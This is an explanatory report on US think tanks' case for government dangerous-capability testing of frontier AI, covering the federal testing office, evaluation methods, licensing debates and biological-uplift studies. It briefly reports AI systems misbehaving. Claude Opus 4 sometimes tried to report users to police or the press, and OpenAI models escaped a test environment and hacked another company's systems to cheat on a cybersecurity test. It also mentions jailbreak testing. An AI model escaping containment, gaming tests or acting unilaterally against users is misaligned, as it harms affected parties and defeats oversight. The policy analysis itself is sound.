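# National-security think tanks' case for government testing of frontier AI models

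## The groups, the federal testing office and the words of the debate

Government testing of AI models means that public officials, as well as the companies that build them, find out what the models can do before or soon after release. The debate is about frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability reached so far, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, check whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause mass harm, which in practice mostly means cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

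In the United States, a small office in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests frontier AI models, and companies take part voluntarily. Since 2023, analysts at several American think tanks have argued that the government should do more of this testing as a national-security task. Most of them add that they are not asking for licensing, which would require a company to get the government's permission to release a model. They also say that testing helps the United States compete with China.

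### The think tanks

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank for defence and foreign policy. Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell, who both held senior posts in Democratic administrations, founded it in 2007, but its staff and advisers come from both parties. It writes for the Pentagon, the White House and Congress. Foundations, governments and companies, including defence contractors and technology firms, fund it. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so the recommendations in its reports are the authors' own.

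RAND is older and far bigger. It began after the Second World War as a research project for the Army Air Forces, became an independent non-profit in 1948, and still runs research centres for the Defense Department. Most of its income comes from federal agencies, and foundations pay for part of its AI work. RAND also runs its own experiments with AI models, so it is closer to being a tester than the other groups are. Its research reports go through peer review, while its commentaries express only the opinions of the people who sign them.

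Caleb Watney and Alec Stapp founded the Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington in 2022 to work on innovation policy, including science funding, skilled immigration, infrastructure permitting and biosecurity. It advises Congress and federal agencies and is funded by grants and individual donations. IFP argues for testing as a group that wants technology to move faster, not as part of the defence establishment.

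Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, set up the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) in 2021. It continues the work of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress created and Schmidt chaired. SCSP studies technological rivalry with China and writes for the White House, Congress and the security agencies. Schmidt's philanthropy has been its main funder. SCSP publishes much of its advice under its own name, so its institutional positions are easier to identify than those of CNAS.

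The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a small group that works only on AI, also joined the argument, as did the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Atlantic Council, large foreign-policy institutes that cover AI among many other subjects. The Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945, joined too, though it focuses more on evidence than on rivalry. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs out of faith in institutions, without evidence that others can verify.

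### The federal testing office

The office has had three names in three years, beginning with the US AI Safety Institute. SiliconANGLE's *US AI Safety Institute will have access to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2024) traces it to an executive order President Biden issued in 2023, while Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) puts the launch in February 2024, so both years appear as its founding date. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST is not a regulator, so an office there can measure a model and publish guidance but cannot forbid anything.

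The institute therefore needed developers' agreement to get access to their models. In August 2024 it signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The memoranda provided for access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described them as not legally binding. The institute planned to give the two companies feedback on safety improvements and to work with its British counterpart.

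Computer scientists at a standards agency can't judge alone whether a model's advice on a pathogen or a warhead is any good. The TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) was formed in November 2024 to bring in the expertise they lacked. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security with its cybersecurity agency (CISA), and the National Institutes of Health. The institute took the chair. Members lend expertise and equipment, develop test methods together, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find out how it fails. Their work ranges from nuclear and biological security to critical infrastructure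 and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026 more than ten agencies had people on the taskforce.

The Trump administration kept the office but changed its purpose. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new body "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its title. Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" (quoted in MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). CAISI stayed inside NIST and, according to NIST (2025), became industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI.

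The new mission is narrower in the harms it covers, as people usually describe it, but broad in its other tasks. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* limits the national-security evaluations to "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI also has to assess adversaries' AI systems, check them for backdoors and covert foreign influence, track how widely other countries adopt them, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the office more work. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* counts seventeen tasks under the plan, including measurement science, voluntary standards, security research, national-security evaluations and the analysis of global competition.

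In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* notes that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies those partners as OpenAI and Anthropic. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Meta had not signed, and in June the White House was publicly pressing it to do so, as Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. An executive order followed that month, and in August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking capabilities, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

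The office got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), at the end of September 2026. The White House had just unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with leading AI companies (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Federal agencies must now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). The office kept its seventeen tasks, and most of the think-tank literature still uses the name CAISI.

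The office's condition changed more than its duties did. In November 2026, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) described an office that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. According to two unnamed former officials, the office's staff now reported informally to the White House. NIST's director was filling in as its head, and none of the six teams on its careers page was hiring at the end of September. The office was still operating, and in October it issued guidance with the NSA and CISA on how developers should handle AI agents (models that carry out many steps on their own) that slip out of control during training or testing.

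### What happens in an evaluation

CAISI evaluates an unreleased American model with the consent of its developer, which often provides a version that customers will never see. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reported when the May 2026 agreements came out that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse or block harmful requests.

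Testers remove the safeguards to find out what the model itself can do. If a tester asks the ordinary version how to make a nerve agent and it refuses, the tester learns that the safeguards worked against that wording, but not whether the model could have given a correct answer. Somebody else may find wording that gets through (a "jailbreak"), or a thief may copy the model and train the refusals away. If the developer releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, no theft is necessary. Testing without safeguards gives an estimate of what an attacker would have if the safeguards failed. A worrying score does not by itself show that the released product is dangerous, because the danger also depends on how likely the safeguards are to fail. CAISI tests that separately, and its agent security team works on jailbreaking and agent hijacking, among other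 attacks.

CAISI's cyber team then runs automated and human-assisted tests of how well the model finds software vulnerabilities, writes code to exploit them and automates the stages of an attack. The chemical and biological team examines the prediction and design of biological molecules and builds benchmarks to track progress from one model to the next. A frontier assessment team works on how to score partial progress. Partial scores matter for long tasks because, without them, a model that completes most of an attack but fails at the last step would get the same zero as a model that could not begin.

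Scoring a model is harder when it acts as an agent. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that older methods looked only at the final result, such as whether the agent had booked the flight, and so could miss a serious mistake along the way. CAISI's staff have also written about cheating in agent evaluations. Someone therefore has to read the record of what the agent did before the model can pass, and a developer close to a release date may not want to allow time for that.

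Some of the work is done in secret. CAISI's task is to lead unclassified evaluations, but its agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part and give feedback through TRAINS. An examiner grading an answer about a nuclear weapon has to know the right answer, which may be secret, and a well-chosen question can reveal nearly as much. The national laboratories and security agencies are therefore hard to replace for this material.

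The developer gets the findings as feedback and decides what to fix. CAISI cannot block a model's release at any point. Officials elsewhere in government get reports, briefings and memos. The public has seen much less, and by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain systems performed.

CAISI needs permission to examine an unreleased American model, but it can download Chinese open-weight models like anyone else, without an agreement. It published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

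### Testing, licensing and rules on conduct

People who argue about "regulating AI" often mean different things by it, and four of them need separating.

Under voluntary testing, the current arrangement in the United States, a developer agrees to submit a model and can stop doing so. The government can still apply pressure, as the White House did with its public appeal to Meta, but Meta would have broken no rule by declining.

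Mandatory testing requires a developer to submit its model for testing, whether or not the tester can stop the release. A company could break this requirement by withholding the model from the tester, but not by getting a bad result, unless the law attached a further duty to the result.

Licensing goes further because it bars a developer from releasing a model until the government gives permission. American drug companies work under such a rule, but carmakers do not. The federal traffic safety agency crashes cars, publishes the data and sets standards, while manufacturers certify their own vehicles and sell them without waiting for approval. Several of the think tanks want a system closer to the one for cars. But if a test must be finished before release and the tester has no deadline, a slow tester can delay a product as much as a licensing office could. The timetable in a testing bill therefore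 deserves as much attention as whether the bill uses the word "licence".

Rules on a developer's conduct apply to the company rather than to any one model, and can require it to secure its systems, report accidents, hire auditors or publish its safety plans. California passed a binding law of this kind in 2025 (SB 53), which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The federal versions are voluntary. The October 2026 guidance, described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, lists ten practices, such as giving agents the least access they need and building ways to cut them off quickly. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that undermine the operator's controls. Dangerous-capability evaluations address a different concern, which is what a model could do in the wrong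 hands, and a model can do well on either count and badly on the other.

The September accord also belongs with the conduct rules. At a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, the signatories promised that each would have its own safety-monitoring team and an outside auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also said they would aim for a board committee to review compliance by the end of January 2027. An auditor hired by the company is not a government tester. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights and technology non-profit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing would play if the largest companies set up their own evaluation systems or hired outside evaluators.

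## Why the government should test models and not leave it to developers

The fullest argument for government testing is in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a paper by Egan, Michaels and Withers. CNAS published it in November 2025 with money from Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' giving, but the views are the authors' own. They call AI risk "a public problem in private hands", because the government has the duty to protect the country while the companies have the technical knowledge.

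1. The people who understand frontier models work at a few companies. The government does not automatically see what those companies are building, and it employs few people who could judge it.
2. Companies now tell the government about their models voluntarily. They are likely to tell it less as disclosure becomes more costly. A company that reports a danger can look worse than a rival that keeps quiet, and future models may need expensive safeguards or a delayed release.
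3. Companies lack the government's secret knowledge of weapons and adversaries, so they cannot tell how much a given capability matters. Nor do they have enough commercial reason to protect interests beyond their own, such as critical infrastructure or diplomatic relations.
4. Defences take time to build. If officials wait for an attack to prove the danger, the defences will come too late.
5. A disaster would turn the public against AI and bring on harsh regulation, much as the accident at Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. Preventing disasters therefore protects the industry too.

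Egan and colleagues also argue that the armed forces and intelligence agencies can't adopt new models quickly and responsibly unless someone in government understands what the models can do. That would justify some testing even if no model were dangerous.

### What officials would do with the results

The authors want the government to build three capacities, and testing matters much more to one of them than to the others.

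"Situational awareness" means knowing what the newest models can do and what follows for security, and it depends mostly on testing. A capability that appears in the best models soon turns up in cheaper, foreign or open-weight ones, so testing a closed American model shows officials what many more people will be able to use later. Officials can use that time to strengthen infrastructure or biodefence. The paper recommends that CAISI lead this work across the government. It also recommends legal protection for company employees who report dangers. This would cover a gap in testing, since employees may know about a model that their company did not hand over to testers.

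"Policy agility" is the ability to change rules quickly. A federal regulation typically takes two or three years. In the 180 days between President Trump's order for an AI Action Plan and the plan's delivery, the length of software task that leading models could complete nearly tripled. Egan and colleagues therefore want officials to write playbooks in advance that set out which legal powers they could use against each kind of danger and who would have to decide. CAISI's evaluations would inform the playbooks, and a working group led by the White House science office and the National Security Council would report to Congress, quarterly at first. However, the proposal doesn't specify which test results should lead to which actions.

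Incident response means containing an accident or attack and learning from it. The paper proposes joint exercises with companies, updated emergency plans, and an AI Security Review Board with the power to subpoena evidence. The model for this board is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which completed only three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. Testing helps least with incident response, though investigators may not know at first whether AI was involved, and people who have studied a model may be able to recognise its output. Testers also need information about incidents, because an accident can reveal a failure they never thought to look for. Egan and Cole Salvador had already written in Just Security in March 2025 that "evaluations alone are insufficient" and called for a central system for reporting AI incidents.

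### What CNAS authors wanted in 2023

The demands were much larger in July 2023, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) was collecting comments on national priorities for AI. In *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”*, Fist, Depp and Withers (2023) asked Congress to create a regulator for frontier AI that would license the release of models and, ideally, their development. Caleb Withers signed both this submission and the 2025 report.

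Under the proposal, a developer would need a licence before training a model with more than around 10^27 operations, as US export controls count them. The threshold was based on computation because nobody could tell from the plans for a model whether it would be dangerous, but developers know beforehand how much computation they will use, and that had been a decent guide to a model's abilities. A training run at the threshold would have cost about $100 million, which only a handful of developers could then afford.

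The same measure would have let officials identify the data centres capable of training such a model. Their operators would have had to meet security standards and check the identity of customers buying very large amounts of computing power, who made up far less than 1 per cent of cloud users. The proposal acknowledged that a fixed threshold would miss more models over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. It called for officials to keep revising the threshold and to evaluate each model as well.

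These demands were not unusual in 2023. GovAI, a British research centre, also raised the possibility of licences, along with reports on large training runs and customer checks, in its answer to the same request, *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence (Response to the OSTP Request for Information)*.

By November 2025, the recommendations had replaced the new regulator and the licence with CAISI and a plan for mandatory testing that the government would hold in reserve. They had also dropped the computing threshold. Meanwhile, CNAS had shifted its interest in data centres from tracking them to getting more of them built. Its *Response to Request For Comment* (2024) described their construction as essential to American leadership in AI. Its March 2025 submission for the Action Plan proposed special zones and faster permits for them, according to a summary in Just Security.

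The tone also changed. Fist and colleagues cited aviation and drug manufacturing as precedents for licensing. Egan and colleagues quote Trump on the need for "smart" rules and give a full page to the European Union as an example of a place where regulation weakened an industry. They also conclude that following the 2023 open letter, which called for a pause in training models larger than GPT-4, would have deprived the country of major breakthroughs.

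Both texts make nearly the same argument, that developers need outside scrutiny and that judging the danger takes government specialists. Models became much more capable between the two, so demands based on risk alone would probably have grown. They did not, probably because both texts were written for an administration that disliked regulation and asked for what it might accept.

### How well the argument holds up

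Expertise is clearly concentrated in the companies. Private firms own almost 94 per cent of the AI computing power in the United States, and people who can design a good evaluation can earn more by training models. This is a reason for government testing, but it is equally a difficulty, because an office without the expertise will produce poor tests.

The prediction that companies will disclose less has weaker support. Google promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to report publicly on its models' capabilities, but Egan and colleagues point out that it took three weeks after launching Gemini 2.5 Pro to publish a brief account and more than a month to publish a fuller safety evaluation. However, a company can be late in reporting to the public and still give government testers early access. A better example is Anthropic, which was criticized for revealing that its Claude Opus 4 model would sometimes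 try to report misbehaving users to the police or the press. Other companies' models were later found to do the same. Egan and colleagues also report that lawyers advised one developer against working with the government on weapons-related tests. This is serious if true, but the only source is one unnamed participant in a private roundtable.

Companies have not generally retreated from voluntary testing since then. In 2025 the authors complained that the documents published with Google's and xAI's latest models did not mention sharing information with the government, but both companies signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026. Meta still had not signed one a month later. Signing does not establish how much a company shares, and a voluntary arrangement can still fail when a company gets a bad test result while a rival is about to launch a model.

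Nuclear weapons are a good example of a risk that takes secret knowledge to assess. Since early 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the country's warheads, to assess what its models know. The claim about incentives needs qualification, because OpenAI and Anthropic both added biosecurity safeguards to their models in 2025 under their own voluntary policies. Commercial incentives therefore produce some protection, but probably too little, because a company bears the full cost of delaying a product but only part of the harm from a catastrophe. Government testing does more to address the missing knowledge than the missing incentive. If a developer remains free to ignore a bad result, officials learn something useful from the test, but the developer's reasons for releasing the model stay largely the same.

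The case against waiting for proof is stronger. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign toxins such as ricin to evade the screening software used by sellers of synthetic DNA. Microsoft worked with industry and government on repairs, but some were still incomplete at the start of November. Officials also cannot rely on forecasts to judge how long they have. In 2022 a group of specialists and forecasters put the chance of an AI system winning gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad at between 2.3 and 8.6 per cent, but a Google system won it. In 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown a jump in hacking ability, an article in Lawfare argued that without more technical talent in government, the next such jump could leave policymakers able only to crack down on a model or put up with it.

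The argument that "waiting is too late" would by itself justify acting on almost any fear, but Egan and colleagues insist that they don't want rules built on speculation. They resolve this conflict through testing, which is far less burdensome than a ban and can replace some of the speculation with measurements. This works only to the extent that the tests measure the real danger.

### The objection that others know more

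One objection to government testing is that other people understand the models better. Developers know how they built a model and how to get the best performance out of it, and private evaluators can specialise and pay more than the civil service. Egan and colleagues accept part of this objection. They suggest that the government keep some expertise of its own while drawing on academics and on federally funded research centres, which are independent bodies with privileged access to government data.

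The argument against leaving testing to developers is that they would be assessing their own models. Fist and colleagues described this as a conflict of interest and also warned about gaming. A developer can tune a model to a familiar test, even unintentionally, until a good score no longer shows that the model is safe. Outsiders can guard against this by keeping some of the test secret. There is also evidence that outside testers find problems. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that working with CAISI and its British counterpart had helped them identify weaknesses in their defences against jailbreaks.

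That evidence does less to favor government over private evaluators, who are also outsiders. Finding a way past a model's safeguards doesn't obviously require state secrets, and a skilled private team might have found the same weaknesses. The case for government over private evaluators has to rest on security clearances and on who pays the evaluator. Clearances are close to decisive for nuclear weapons but matter less for hacking, where private firms have much of the expertise. The government can also grant a clearance to a contractor. An evaluator paid by the developer has a reason to keep the developer happy. Fist and colleagues proposed reducing this conflict of interest through accreditation, fees that don't depend on the result, and a ban on selling the same client other services.

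So the government has to do some of the testing and decide who else may see its secrets. It does not follow that a federal office must run every test. Giving the security agencies too much of the work is also risky. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, takes the threats seriously but fears that frontier AI could come under the control of the intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". He wants civilian agencies, Congress and outside parties to share the power. His worry applies most strongly to classified testing, where it is hardest for the public to check the testers.

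### What the nuclear comparison supports

Egan and Salvador tell the nuclear story more fully in their Just Security article. More than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by 1984 nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed expansion. Egan and Salvador cite a statistical analysis that associates the accident with a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction worldwide. After the much deadlier explosion at Chernobyl in 1986, countries became more than 90 per cent less likely to build nuclear plants.

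The accidents were not the only cause. American utilities had begun cancelling reactor orders in the mid-1970s, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly. Even if the backlash was the main cause, it isn't clear that the lesson is to test more. Egan and colleagues themselves stress that Three Mile Island killed nobody and that its containment worked. If an accident without deaths can ruin an industry, tests designed to catch mass-casualty dangers may do little to prevent the next backlash. The reactor also had a federal licence, so a lack of government scrutiny beforehand cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison supports caution and a competent response to accidents, but it supports testing only if the tests can be shown to catch the failures that frighten people.

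An earlier CNAS commentary (2023) used the Chernobyl analogy to warn about Beijing's haste in AI and did not suggest that American public opinion was the concern.

Aviation is a better precedent for the claim that government checks build trust. Early airline leaders asked for federal safety rules because they expected passengers to feel safer, and Egan and colleagues credit the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), founded in 1958, with making the industry's expansion possible. They concede that aircraft fail in more visible and predictable ways than AI does. Another difference is that the FAA must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. That power may have built as much trust as the tests did, and Egan and colleagues were no longer asking for a similar power over AI.

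The backlash theory had a small trial in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into another company's systems to cheat on a cybersecurity test, with no human directing them. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) called this "a shift from theory to reality". Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported renewed calls for regulation. But the bills before Congress had not yet produced "real accountability", according to Rep. Lieu's office, and the next few months brought no halt comparable to the one in reactor building. That doesn't refute the theory, since opposition to nuclear power took years to build. The incident also complicates the case for testing, because it happened during a test. An office that examines hacking ability in models without safeguards could cause the same kind of accident,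 and will need containment at least as good as the developers'.

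## Testing for help with biological and chemical weapons

Tests can replace speculation only if they measure the right thing, which is hard to identify for biological weapons. Much of the relevant science is already in libraries and on the internet, so a model that repeats it adds little danger. Testers therefore measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they already had.

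Official concern began in 2023, when Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, carried a dozen test tubes into a briefing next to the White House. According to RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026), the tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled properly, and Casagrande said a chatbot had given him the recipe. The demonstration got officials' attention, but it couldn't establish uplift, because it didn't compare the chatbot's help with what the same person could have found through a search engine, and Casagrande was already an expert.

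### Three kinds of test

Knowledge benchmarks are fixed sets of questions, which a computer can often mark. In April 2025 researchers reported that OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, by Georgia Adamson and Gregory Allen. Benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, which makes them useful for comparing models. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that builds such tests, combines several into a single index, which its *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* shows rising across model generations. Some newer models score below older ones in the same family, but only because they refuse more of the questions.

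A benchmark can't show whether anyone could use the answers. Specialists write the questions in technical language, and a beginner wouldn't know to ask them. A reader commenting on SecureBio's article asked how anyone would prove that a higher score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory, which benchmarks alone cannot do.

In a task-by-task assessment, testers divide the path to an attack into steps and ask experts how much a model helps with each. For *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,010 open-ended prompts about attacks with bacteria and gave them to an open-weight model. They discarded refusals and nonsensical answers, leaving 942. Fifteen specialists in microbiology, biodefence and covert operations rated these answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty and danger to the public,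 and estimated how likely an ordinary user would be to accept each one instead of looking elsewhere.

Ackerman and colleagues designed this method because they thought existing benchmarks ignored the parts of an attack that aren't biology, treated all attackers as equally able, and measured whether an answer was right but not whether it was more useful than search engine results. The method is good at locating the steps where a model helps most, so a developer can see what to block. It still relies on experts guessing what an attacker would do with the model's output.

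Only a controlled trial measures uplift directly. Researchers assign people at random to work with or without the model, set everyone the same task and compare the results. Trials are slow and usually small. It would be unethical to have participants make a real weapon, so they write a plan that they will never carry out, or work with a harmless substitute.

### RAND's 2024 trial

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested whether chatbots available in the summer of 2023 helped people plan a biological attack. They wrote four scenarios, including one about a doomsday cult and one about a private military company, and gave each to three teams of three researchers. One team per scenario had only the internet, and the other two each had a chatbot as well. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to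 write their plans.

Eight experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), half of them judging the biology and half the operation. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores using a geometric mean, the square root of their product, so that a good operational plan could not make up for unworkable biology. One team scored 4.50 for its operation and 1.25 for its biology, which gave it a combined score of 2.37, compared with 2.88 under an ordinary average.

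Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64 per cent of the time. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

A team's makeup seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. Mouton and colleagues added three teams outside the main comparison. Two had little experience of either biology or chatbots, and they came last and third from last of the fifteen teams. The other, made up of people skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards, came first. However, its members relied mostly on the scientific literature, and their plan did not go through the full scoring process, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

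The trial was too small to rule out a useful amount of help. The published figures imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so a real gain of three-quarters of a point would be consistent with the result. The chatbots also had their safeguards on, and one refused so many questions that its users went back to Google. The trial therefore measured how much the safeguards hindered users as well as how much information the models could provide.

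Walsh (2024) discussed the limits of such studies in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and noted that RAND had not identified the chatbots. He also quoted RAND's conclusion that such chatbots do not add to the danger of a biological attack by a non-state group. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Mouton and colleagues were more careful in their key findings, acknowledging that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful.

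### Why RAND's conclusions moved

Brent and McKelvey (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which RAND published on the last day of 2025. They questioned three models from 2024 about producing a known virus from synthetic DNA and judged the models' guidance accurate. They concluded that models could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon.

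They also disputed an assumption behind many reassuring assessments, that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people learn by working beside someone who has it. Their main counterexample was a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They took his success as evidence that the elements of such a project can be put into words, and that a language model can therefore supply them.

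The two RAND publications disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Mouton and colleagues asked whether people with a chatbot wrote better plans than people with a search engine, while Brent and McKelvey asked whether the models' instructions were correct. Correct instructions may give no uplift if anyone could have found them elsewhere. Brent and McKelvey did not compare the models with other sources or have beginners try the work in a laboratory, and one attacker's success doesn't show how many others tried and failed. Their paper gives good reason to doubt that the need for tacit knowledge will protect us, but only weak evidence that risk has already increased.

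Companies' own assessments were changing too. Adamson and Allen recount for CSIS that in the first half of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their models gave little or no help beyond what the internet offered. By April 2025, OpenAI expected its models to cross its high-risk threshold soon. Anthropic had run a trial of weapons planning and acquisition with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It treated a score of 80 per cent as the point at which a model substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse. One employee scored 91 per cent, but the average stayed below 80. Anthropic moved to stricter protections with its next major model, Claude Opus 4.

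By August 2026 RAND was mostly asking what to do about the danger. Steph Guerra, who had earlier built up the government's capacity to test models at NIST, led *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*. In the press release, RAND (2026) quoted her as saying that AI "is lowering the technical, operational and motivational barriers" to biological attacks. The report proposes nine measures:

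- three to restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, including safeguards for open models and controlled access to sensitive ones
- one to extend the screening of customers and products to more of the materials a weapon would need
- two to detect misuse, by monitoring how people use models and by sharing warning signs between companies, agencies and countries
- three to deter attacks, through early warning, tracing attacks to their source, and a quick response to outbreaks

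None of the nine is a test. Testing would help officials decide which models need the access controls, but it is secondary here, whereas the CNAS plan puts it first. One reason is that RAND's team considers several types of attacker. Cutting off information and materials might stop a lone individual, but a state weapons programme can work around those barriers, so the team relies more on raising the cost of an attack and the chance of getting caught. Evidence about how much a model helps beginners is therefore very useful for assessing the threat from lone individuals, but it has almost no bearing on state programmes.

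Guerra told Axios for *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". But she argues, as Egan and colleagues at CNAS do, that some defences take years to build. RAND's position therefore changed partly because models improved and partly because its researchers applied a different standard of proof. In 2024 they wanted to know whether chatbots made a measurable difference, but in 2026 they thought it reasonable to prepare before anyone could measure one.

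Much of RAND's other recent work also concerns preparation. In *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use*, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) observed that researchers had worked hard on evaluating models but had produced few practical steps for reducing the risk. RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* came out of workshops in January and May 2026 at which specialists tried to turn such steps into plans. For *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. These exercises can expose gaps in the government's response, but they can't be used to estimate how likely the scenario is.

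### Beginners in a laboratory

The best public evidence on uplift comes from outside the think tanks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off.

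The participants worked alone on five tasks that together served as a proxy for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus harmless to people. They had safety training but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to request. The judges did not know which group a sample came from. Hong and colleagues publicly registered the trial before the work began, with completion of the three central tasks as the main outcome.

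Four of the 77 people with AI completed those tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). With only nine successes in the whole trial, the comparison is weak evidence about whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. They calculated that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

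The results for individual tasks are more informative. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it, a difference just short of statistical significance by the usual standard. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, and the difference was significant. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of the AI group than of the other group reached that step.

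After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so it might have made participants about a quarter less likely to succeed or more than two and a half times as likely. They put the probability that AI helped at all at roughly 85 per cent. The analysis suggests a small but uncertain benefit. It deserves less weight than one chosen in advance, but it seems a fairer summary than the 5.2 and 6.6 per cent figures alone.

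Hong and colleagues offer several reasons why models that score so well on written tests helped so little in the lab. Beginners often can't recognise a wrong answer, and in one task the models frequently produced incorrect genetic sequences. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, presumably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

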